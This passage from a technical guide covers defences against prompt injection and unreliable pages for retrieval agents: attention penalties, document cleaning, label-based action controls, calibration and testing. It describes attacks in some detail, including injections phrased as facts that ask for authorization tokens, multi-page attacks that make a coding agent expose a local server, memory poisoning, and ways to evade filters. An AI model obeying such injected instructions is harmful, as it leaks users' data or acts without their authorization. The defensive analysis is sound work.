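The first term is the ordinary raw score, which determines how much token *i* draws on token *j*. *B* is a table with one entry for each pair of labels. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set its entries to zero, except for a large penalty wherever the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text.

In the earlier example, three tokens with raw scores of 2, 3 and 3 receive 16%, 42% and 42% of the attention. If the third token is untrusted and the penalty is 10, its score falls to −7 and the shares become 27%, 73% and 0.003%. Subtracting a penalty always lowers a score, whereas OpenDecoder multiplied scores by a document's quality, which could accidentally raise a negative score.

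Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary conversations, questions and coding tasks to get the model used to the labels. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected command that the correct answer ignores. The results on Llama-3-8B include two attacks that use full access to the model's weights. GCG searches for a suffix, and NeuExe searches for a trigger.

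| Model | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor | GCG | NeuExe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% | 50.7% | 48.4% |
| Same fine-tuning, no labels | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 19.7% |
| Labels and penalty | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

(The paper's text gives 0.9% for the last figure.) Most of the protection comes from the penalty. When the researchers removed it from the finished model, the attack success rate on SEP rose to 72%, more than twice the rate of the original model. Even attacks with full access to the network mostly failed, because an attacker can choose the words but can't change their label.

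Claude Sonnet 5 judged usefulness by comparing the new model's answers with the original's on 805 general prompts. After a correction for length, the new model won 49% of the comparisons for Llama, 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43% for Mistral-7B. Equal quality would give 50%, so only Mistral lost much usefulness. Skipping the first training stage left the protection intact but cut Llama's win rate to 29%.

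#### Whether the application can supply the labels

These comparisons don't measure the main drawback for an agent that searches, which is that it loses the use of the documents it retrieves. The penalty suppresses everything labelled untrusted, including facts, as the researchers acknowledge. They avoided this in their training examples by labelling only the injected command as untrusted and the passage around it as permitted, but an application that could identify the command could just delete it.

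Without such a line, the developer must either label the maker's whole support page untrusted, which hides the 1.2 bar figure from the model, or label it permitted, which removes the protection against the comment. The design works much better when the page's structure shows who wrote what. The software that fetches the page could then label the maker's text permitted and the visitors' comments untrusted, provided it keeps them apart when it cuts the page into pieces. The agent would still lose anything useful in the comments.

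The method also assumes that the system prompt comes before all untrusted text, because the table has no penalty for the system prompt. If a developer added sandwiching by repeating the system prompt after the documents, the untrusted text could influence the repeated prompt and, through it, the answer. Zhang, Huang and Gu didn't test that combination or any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

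### Cleaning documents before the model reads them

Pai's own method, PARSE, edits a document instead of suppressing it.

1. One model identifies the document's field, such as law or medicine, and scores how far the text tries to direct its reader.
2. Documents that score below 0.5 get a simple paraphrase. The rest continue through the full process.
3. A model scores each sentence for how likely it is to be an injection, taking into account that "shall" is normal in a regulation. It also lists the facts in the document.
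4. A stronger model rewrites suspicious sentences and keeps the others, and must include every listed fact.
5. Another check looks for missing facts and sends the document back once if it finds any.

PARSE judges sentences by their content and doesn't use their origin. The title of Pai's paper describes it as provenance-aware, but PARSE's record contains scores and extracted facts. SearchInject, by contrast, withholds a suspicious page entirely.

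| Defence | ASR | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Paraphrasing everything | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but it stopped only four more attacks out of 122 than spotlighting did, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it. Its improvement over no defence wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the surviving traces, only 42% of the injected sentences scored high enough to trigger the strongest rewriting.

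The list of facts is there because simple paraphrasing can lose them. Given a filing with exact sales figures for two years, simple paraphrasing produced a sentence about "substantial revenue growth" and dropped every number. Yet PARSE uses simple paraphrasing on 59% of the documents because they seem to contain few instructions, and Pai found no evidence that this reduces attacks.

The attacks in this test didn't target PARSE, but Pai names two ways an attacker could. One is to keep the document's score low so that it gets only the simple paraphrase. The other is to write the command as a fact, for example that an audit requires sending authorization tokens to a certain address. If PARSE records that sentence as a fact, it will preserve it by design.

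PARSE costs about one cent per document and runs when a document enters a collection, so it suits a company's own files. An agent on the open web would have to wait for three to five model calls for every new page.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The methods so far try to keep the model from obeying instructions in retrieved text. Ordinary software can restrict what happens if the model obeys them anyway. For the boiler, such a system could work as follows.

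1. The software labels everything from the web as untrusted.
2. Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text inherits the label.
3. Before each action, the software checks the label against a rule. Under one such rule, the agent may not send an email based on untrusted text unless the user approves it.

Even if the visitor's comment completely persuaded the model, the software would still not send the address. For actions the rule covers, whether an attack succeeds depends on the labels and the code, so cleverer wording doesn't help. Chang and colleagues describe such controls as a way to limit the influence of untrusted content on sensitive actions, and they point out several gaps.

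The first is lost usefulness. Untrusted pages often contain information that the task needs, so blocking all their influence can make the task impossible. The boiler's owner wants the manual to influence the heating app, so the software has to allow that. Someone who tampered with the manual could then misuse the app. A developer can reduce the damage by letting the software clear warnings without approval but requiring approval for any other change.

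Asking the user to approve an action is a weaker safeguard if the user can't see what the agent saw. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page's code, where the browser doesn't display it, or encode it in a form that the model understands but a person doesn't. The request for approval should therefore show the exact action and recipient as well as the source.

Limits on actions also don't protect the content of the answer. The valve seller's guide can do harm even if the agent can't use email or an app, because the user will read 2.5 bar and open the filling valve. To protect the answer, the agent still has to estimate how reliable each document is.

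Finally, text can lose its label between sessions. Chang and colleagues analyse an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an untrusted document plants a rule in the assistant's long-term memory. In a later session, the rule can return as trusted guidance. Software that tracks labels only within a session won't catch this, so the memory has to store the label along with the text.

### Injections through trusted sources

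Labels are assigned by a policy, and the policy can be wrong about a particular document. Chang and colleagues compare the same malicious email sent from outside a company and from inside it. The company's system treats outside mail as untrusted and staff mail as trusted. If the attacker works for the company or has taken over an employee's account, the email is labelled trusted and the controls on untrusted text don't apply. The rings inside a modified network would fail in the same way.

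The same request can also be legitimate from one person and an attack from another. An email asking for details of a planned share offering may be a colleague's normal request or an outsider's attempt to steal the information. Even if a colleague sent it, the agent should not automatically reply, because the trust label doesn't authorize every instruction in the message. The user's task and the company's rules still limit what the agent may do. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the agent should mention the request and leave the reply to the user.

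Some attacks defeat checks that look at one document at a time. In one, a web page contains instructions for a coding agent to start a local server that shares its files, then visit a second page. The second page contains instructions to open the server to the internet and send its address to the attacker, so neither page describes the whole attack. In another, an invoice contains an instruction to forward the invoice only if the user asks to pay it, so testing the agent with a request for a summary reveals nothing wrong.

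Tests for injected instructions often miss some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks along nine properties, including the source's label, whether the attack comes in several parts and whether it depends on a condition. They found that 13% of the possible pairs of categories never appeared in any benchmark. They then rewrote 40 existing test cases based on these gaps and found successful attacks that the originals had missed. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to the kinds of attack tested.

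### Graded trust or a fixed rule

An agent could follow instructions from reliable documents and ignore those from unreliable ones. Employees similarly act on requests from colleagues and on company manuals without checking each sentence with a manager. An agent that asked for permission every time would be slow, and people who see too many requests for approval may stop reading them.

If a high reliability score allowed a document to give instructions, attackers could control the agent by raising that score. They have already forged authority, captured the top ranks and made false pages agree, and each of these can raise a score. Following a malicious instruction can also do harm that is harder to prevent or undo than the harm from a false fact. A user can check a doubtful pressure figure before acting on it, but can't take back an address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

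An agent can avoid most of this by following a fixed rule never to treat retrieved text as a command, while varying how much it trusts the text's claims. It can still follow the boiler manual, because the user's request authorizes it to do what clearing the warning requires, and nothing more. A developer can also grant standing permission, such as permission to follow a project's own instruction files, without extending it to every file in the project.

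The rule has to apply to actions, because a ban on text that looks like an order is easy to evade. In SearchGEO, hidden text worked better when it was phrased as a false finding than as an order, and Pai's audit example also rephrases an order as a fact. In the boiler example, a page might state that the warranty requires the owner to email their address. The agent can report that claim and judge how likely it is to be true, but it shouldn't send anything, because the user didn't ask it to register a warranty.

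Retrieved text that asks for more caution is harder to handle. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude be less wary of unverified text in a user's message that supposedly comes from the business running the service, if that text asks Claude to be safer. Extending that exception to web pages would let an attacker disable the agent by planting a page that tells it not to answer. A retrieved warning is a good reason to check something or tell the user about it, but the agent shouldn't stop work merely because a page tells it to.

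A developer can test the rule by giving the agent the same document twice, once asking it to summarize the document and once asking it to carry out the steps. The agent gives the document too much authority if it acts on the steps when asked only for a summary, and it ignores its user's authority if it refuses harmless steps that the user asked it to carry out.

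## Setting thresholds and checking that distrust is calibrated

A page may be good enough to quote in a summary but not to justify a payment. An agent that scores documents therefore needs a cut-off that depends on the task as well as the page.

### Deriving the cut-off from benefits and harms

Let *p* be the probability that a document is reliable, *B* the benefit of using it if it is reliable, and *C* the harm of using it if it isn't. Ignoring the document counts as zero. Using it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is above zero when

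$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the boiler's owner only wants to read about cold pressures, a good page might bring a benefit of 1 and a bad one a harm of 4. The cut-off is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent is about to pay a deposit to a repair firm named on the page, the harm might be 99 times the benefit, which raises the cut-off to 0.99. A page that is 90% likely to be reliable is good enough for reading but not for the payment.

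*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar rule in medicine, which is to treat a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

A developer who can't put numbers on *B* and *C* can work backwards from a choice. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer could similarly ask users how sure they would want to be before the agent acted on a page.

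The agent may also be able to check a page, for example by searching for its main claim or asking the user. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but counts as a loss of *r*. Checking is better than ignoring the page when *p* is above *r*/*B*, and better than using the page unchecked when *p* is below 1 − *r*/*C*. If *r* is 0.2, the agent should check pages with *p* between 0.2 and 0.95 for the reading task. For the payment, the range is 0.2 to 0.998, so the agent should check almost every page it relies on before it pays.

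Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested three injection detectors that could allow an input, block it or refer it to a reviewer, GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each system had to refer more than 91.8% of the 47,611 test inputs, and it still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. Because the systems referred almost everything, they couldn't be much better than the reviewer. The researchers had set the reviewer to avoid missing attacks, even if it flagged a very large share of harmless inputs, and it flagged 98.6% of those in its own calibration data.

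### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, and most scores aren't probabilities even if they run from 0 to 1. For example, a page at SearchInject's threshold of about 0.97 doesn't have a 97% chance of being planted. Zhou and colleagues trained the model as if planted and honest pages were equally common, and they don't guarantee that its output is calibrated.

To convert scores, a developer collects documents that the system has scored, checks by hand which ones are reliable, and fits a curve. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve:

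$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here, *s* is the score, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* shifts it sideways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling, another common method, as the special case where *b* is zero.

Suppose the fit gives *a* = 8 and *b* = −4. A score of 0.75 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.96. The 0.8 cut-off for reading corresponds to a score of about 0.67. The highest possible score, 1, becomes only 0.982, so no page can reach the 0.99 cut-off. An agent with only this score should never make the payment without a further check.

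Isotonic fitting requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability, so the curve need not be S-shaped. Suppose a developer sorts the checked documents into five equal groups, from lowest score to highest, and the shares of reliable documents are 20%, 50%, 40%, 80% and 90%. The third group's share is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 45%. Isotonic fitting is more flexible than a logistic curve, but with only a few hundred documents it may fit noise in the data.

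Neither method adds information. In the boiler search, the valve seller's guide scored 0.90 and the maker's manual scored 0.75, so any curve that rises with the score will give the guide a probability at least as high as the manual's. The probabilities can be right on average over many searches and still put these two documents in the wrong order.

In Lan and colleagues' results, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the detector Prompt Guard 2 from 0.82 to 0.57, but the detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. Scaling raised the ECE of GPT-5.5, used as a detector, from 0.22 to 0.27. Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, had an ECE of 0.54 without scaling. A developer should test a claim of calibration on the agent's own documents before accepting it.

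### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the scores are probabilities. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which retrieved snippets to keep.

1. Choose the share of relevant snippets that the filter may lose, α. For example, α = 0.1 means keeping at least 90%.
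2. Collect *n* snippets that are known to be relevant, and measure how far each one is from its query.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 snippets and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
4. Keep every new snippet whose distance is no larger than that.

When a new relevant snippet is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This proof is complete except for ties and works for any score, although a poor score will let in more irrelevant text.

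The researchers tried two scores, one from embeddings and one from GPT-4o's relevance ratings. On NeuCLIR, one of their two collections, they also compared the answers with facts that people had listed.

| Relevant snippets to keep | Embeddings: text removed | Embeddings: answer F1 | GPT-4o: text removed | GPT-4o: answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 22% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.71 |
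| 90% | 35% | 0.70 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.68 |

Both versions met their targets on both collections. By comparison, a fixed similarity cut-off of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between queries. A cut-off of 0.60 kept only 43%. Answer quality improves only slightly, and the main benefit is that the developer knows roughly how much relevant text the filter will lose.

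The guarantee covers only relevance, as judged by Llama 3.3, so the method would protect the valve seller's guide from removal. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many bad snippets get through. And it is an average over all queries, so a filter could keep 95% of relevant snippets overall but lose most of those on one rare topic. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) calls the restriction to an average fundamental to the standard method.

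Other conformal methods filter the answer instead of the documents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, split each answer into separate claims, scored every claim and removed those below a cut-off, aiming for a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, to contain no false claim. An empty answer meets that standard, and the method produced many empty answers when the target was strict. Small models trained to recognize whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

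### Why an attacker breaks the guarantee

The proof only works if the old and new documents are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change any of the probabilities. Ordinary changes, such as switching the model that writes the claims, can violate this. When the researchers set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered claims written by Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on maths problems.

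Accuracy fell sharply when some of the true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data helped only if there were enough of them. When a quarter of the test claims were false replacements but only a tenth of the calibration claims were, accuracy stayed far below the target. Matching the two shares restored accuracy but left many more answers empty. An agent's developer wouldn't know the right share in advance.

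An attacker makes this worse by choosing documents that pass the filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the planted pages in its calibration data. An attacker with a copy of the filter writes 20 versions of a page, finds two that pass and publishes only those. The filter then catches none of that attacker's pages. Collecting more of the old planted pages wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate more precise for pages this attacker no longer publishes. Even without an adaptive attacker, SearchInject withheld more clean pages on new queries than its limit allowed.

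### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a filter catches 80% of bad documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones, which is about what SearchInject achieved on its calibration queries. The share of its alarms that are right, called precision, also depends on how common bad documents are. If π is the share of documents that are bad, TPR the share of bad ones that the filter catches and FPR the share of good ones that it flags, then

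$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 documents.

| Bad documents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 450 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 500 | 14% |

In many published tests, a large share of the cases are attacks, so their results look like the first row or better. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. They also tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Changing only the proportion of harmless but suspicious-looking cases moved the precision between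 0.039 and 0.117.

Even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. Its precision was 0.893 when one input in ten was an injection and 0.070 when one in 1,000 was. Tools that look for invented references have the same problem. If 2% of all references were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged in *HALLMARK* (2026) would be genuine.

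False alarms also add up over a task. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of good pages will withhold at least one good page in 5% of searches that return ten of them, and in 22% of tasks that read 50. The problem is worse for filters that scan a long document in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document that a detector reads in 402 overlapping windows. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, the chance of flagging a harmless document is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%.

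### How common bad pages are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the best count of injected pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts and on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. At that rate, only about one in 780 alarms from the filter above would be correct.

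Most of these pages pose little danger. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections, often to disrupt or detect AI crawlers, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarize such pages, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when the input was plain text, and about 1% or less when it kept the page's structure.

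But eight in a million is probably too low for an agent that searches. Scanning for known phrases misses new wording, and a crawl counts every page equally, whereas attackers try to rank at the top of particular searches. A similar Google scan of web crawls, which left out most social media, found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were unsophisticated.

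Nobody seems to have measured how many web pages are poisoned. That would be harder, because a false page need not contain any telltale phrase. The closest figure is from Dong and colleagues, who found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. Such sites can still publish correct pages, and a poisoned page can look much more respectable. At that rate, a filter for unreliable pages with the same error rates as the one above would be right about 88% of the pages it flagged.

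A developer should therefore estimate separate base rates for injected pages and unreliable pages, and should expect both rates to be higher for questions with money at stake.

### When a filter is worth having

Whether a filter helps depends on the base rate and the consequences of a mistake. If one document in 1,000 is bad, a flagged page is still 86% likely to be good. That is above the 0.8 cut-off for the reading task, so the agent should use the page, or check it if checking takes little effort. It is below the 0.99 cut-off for the payment, so the agent shouldn't use the page for that task.

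Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, turns this into a single score called net benefit. Each good document the agent uses adds 1, and each bad one subtracts *C*/*B*. The table gives the totals for 100,000 documents and the same filter.

| Bad documents | Task | Use everything | Use what the filter passes | Use nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Reading | 99,500 | 99,320 | 0 |
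| 1 in 1,000 | Payment | 90,000 | 97,420 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | Reading | 50,000 | 81,550 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | Payment | −900,000 | −108,450 | 0 |

In the first row, the filter does slightly more harm than good, because it withholds 500 good pages to stop 80 bad ones that would have done little damage. In the last row, it stops most of the harm, but an agent that paid based on the remaining pages would still do worse than one that never paid.

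The same calculation can show that a test is misleading. Lan and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review. Their three systems averaged penalties of 1.35 to 1.39 per input at the 1% target. Blocking every input would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. They warn against applying these penalties to a working system, where most inputs would be harmless and blocking everything would make the system useless.

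### An acceptance test

Before release, the developer should test the whole agent on five sets of documents, each with some correct pages.

| Set | Contents | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct pages, including some from little-known sources and some that discuss prompt injection | Use them |
| Noisy | Correct pages among irrelevant and unhelpful ones | Find the answer, and search again or decline if it is missing |
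| False | Correct pages and copies with the answer changed | Lower its confidence, then prefer the better source or check |
| Coordinated | Several planted pages that agree, next to correct ones | Avoid treating them as independent evidence |
| Injected | Pages with both useful facts and planted commands | Use the facts and ignore the commands |

The clean set should include articles about prompt injection because they set off simple detectors. Google found that most matches in a naive search for injections were harmless, such as research papers and security tutorials.

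The developer should write down the costs, thresholds and pass marks before seeing any results. *Passing the Test You Trained On (2026)* set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts that it used for the evaluation. This favours the detectors, because a working system has to set its threshold before it sees the texts it will judge.

**Checks should use documents from new sources.** Shire and Kim added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to a detector's training data. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar test examples, but stayed at 31% on security-related prompts from public collections. Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the detector rated many of these harmless prompts as almost certain attacks. Abbasi and colleagues saw a comparable failure to detect attacks when detectors they had trained on one benchmark did no better than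 chance on another.

**Calibration should be measured separately for each set of documents.** NOVA's models were fairly well calibrated when given only a correct passage, but badly calibrated when false passages were added. An average across both cases could have hidden this difference. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found a detector with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 on harmless and attacked documents together, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. If a detector assigns a probability of zero to ten attacks among 10,000 documents, those mistakes add at most 0.001 to the overall ECE.

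The 0.91 is better read as a measure of how safe the attacks looked than as a measure of calibration. On a set that contains only attacks, even a perfectly calibrated detector will show an error unless it is certain about every one. If 30% of the documents with a score of 0.3 are attacks, the score is well calibrated, but those attacks alone will show an error of 0.7. In Biswas's tests, detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less.

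Testers should measure the harm that missed pages do as well as count the misses. Twenty missed pages that each do 4 units of harm do 80 in total, which is less than the 99 units done by one missed page that triggers a bad payment. The tester should therefore record what the agent did after each miss. If the agent ignored a missed command, the miss did no harm in that run, though it might in another.

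Testers should count how often the agent rejects good documents and report these errors for each source and topic. Chen and colleagues found that the model most resistant to attacks rejected real software in eight of ten clean cases. The clean set has to be large. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 good pages will usually produce between one and ten false alarms, which is too imprecise to detect a rise to 0.65%.

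**The developer should have someone attack the filter.** Only one of the eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit included attackers who adapt. The attacker should know the features and cut-offs the filter uses and have a private copy of it to practise on. The developer should record how many attempts each success took and repeat the test after every change to the filter, the retriever or the model. If the developer trains the filter on the successful attacks, the next test needs new attacks.

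**Measurement should continue after release.** Reviewing only the flagged documents measures the filter's precision but doesn't show what it missed. Unreliable pages are fairly common, so a random sample of the documents that passed can reveal missed ones. Injected pages are too rare for this to work. At eight in a million, a sample of 10,000 pages would contain none 92% of the time. The developer can instead regularly insert harmless test injections into a copy of the live system and track how many the filter catches. A sudden rise or fall in the share of pages flagged is a reason to label a new sample and refit the probabilities. Until the developer has done so, the agent should check with the user before taking any action that would have relied on the old 0.99 cut-off.
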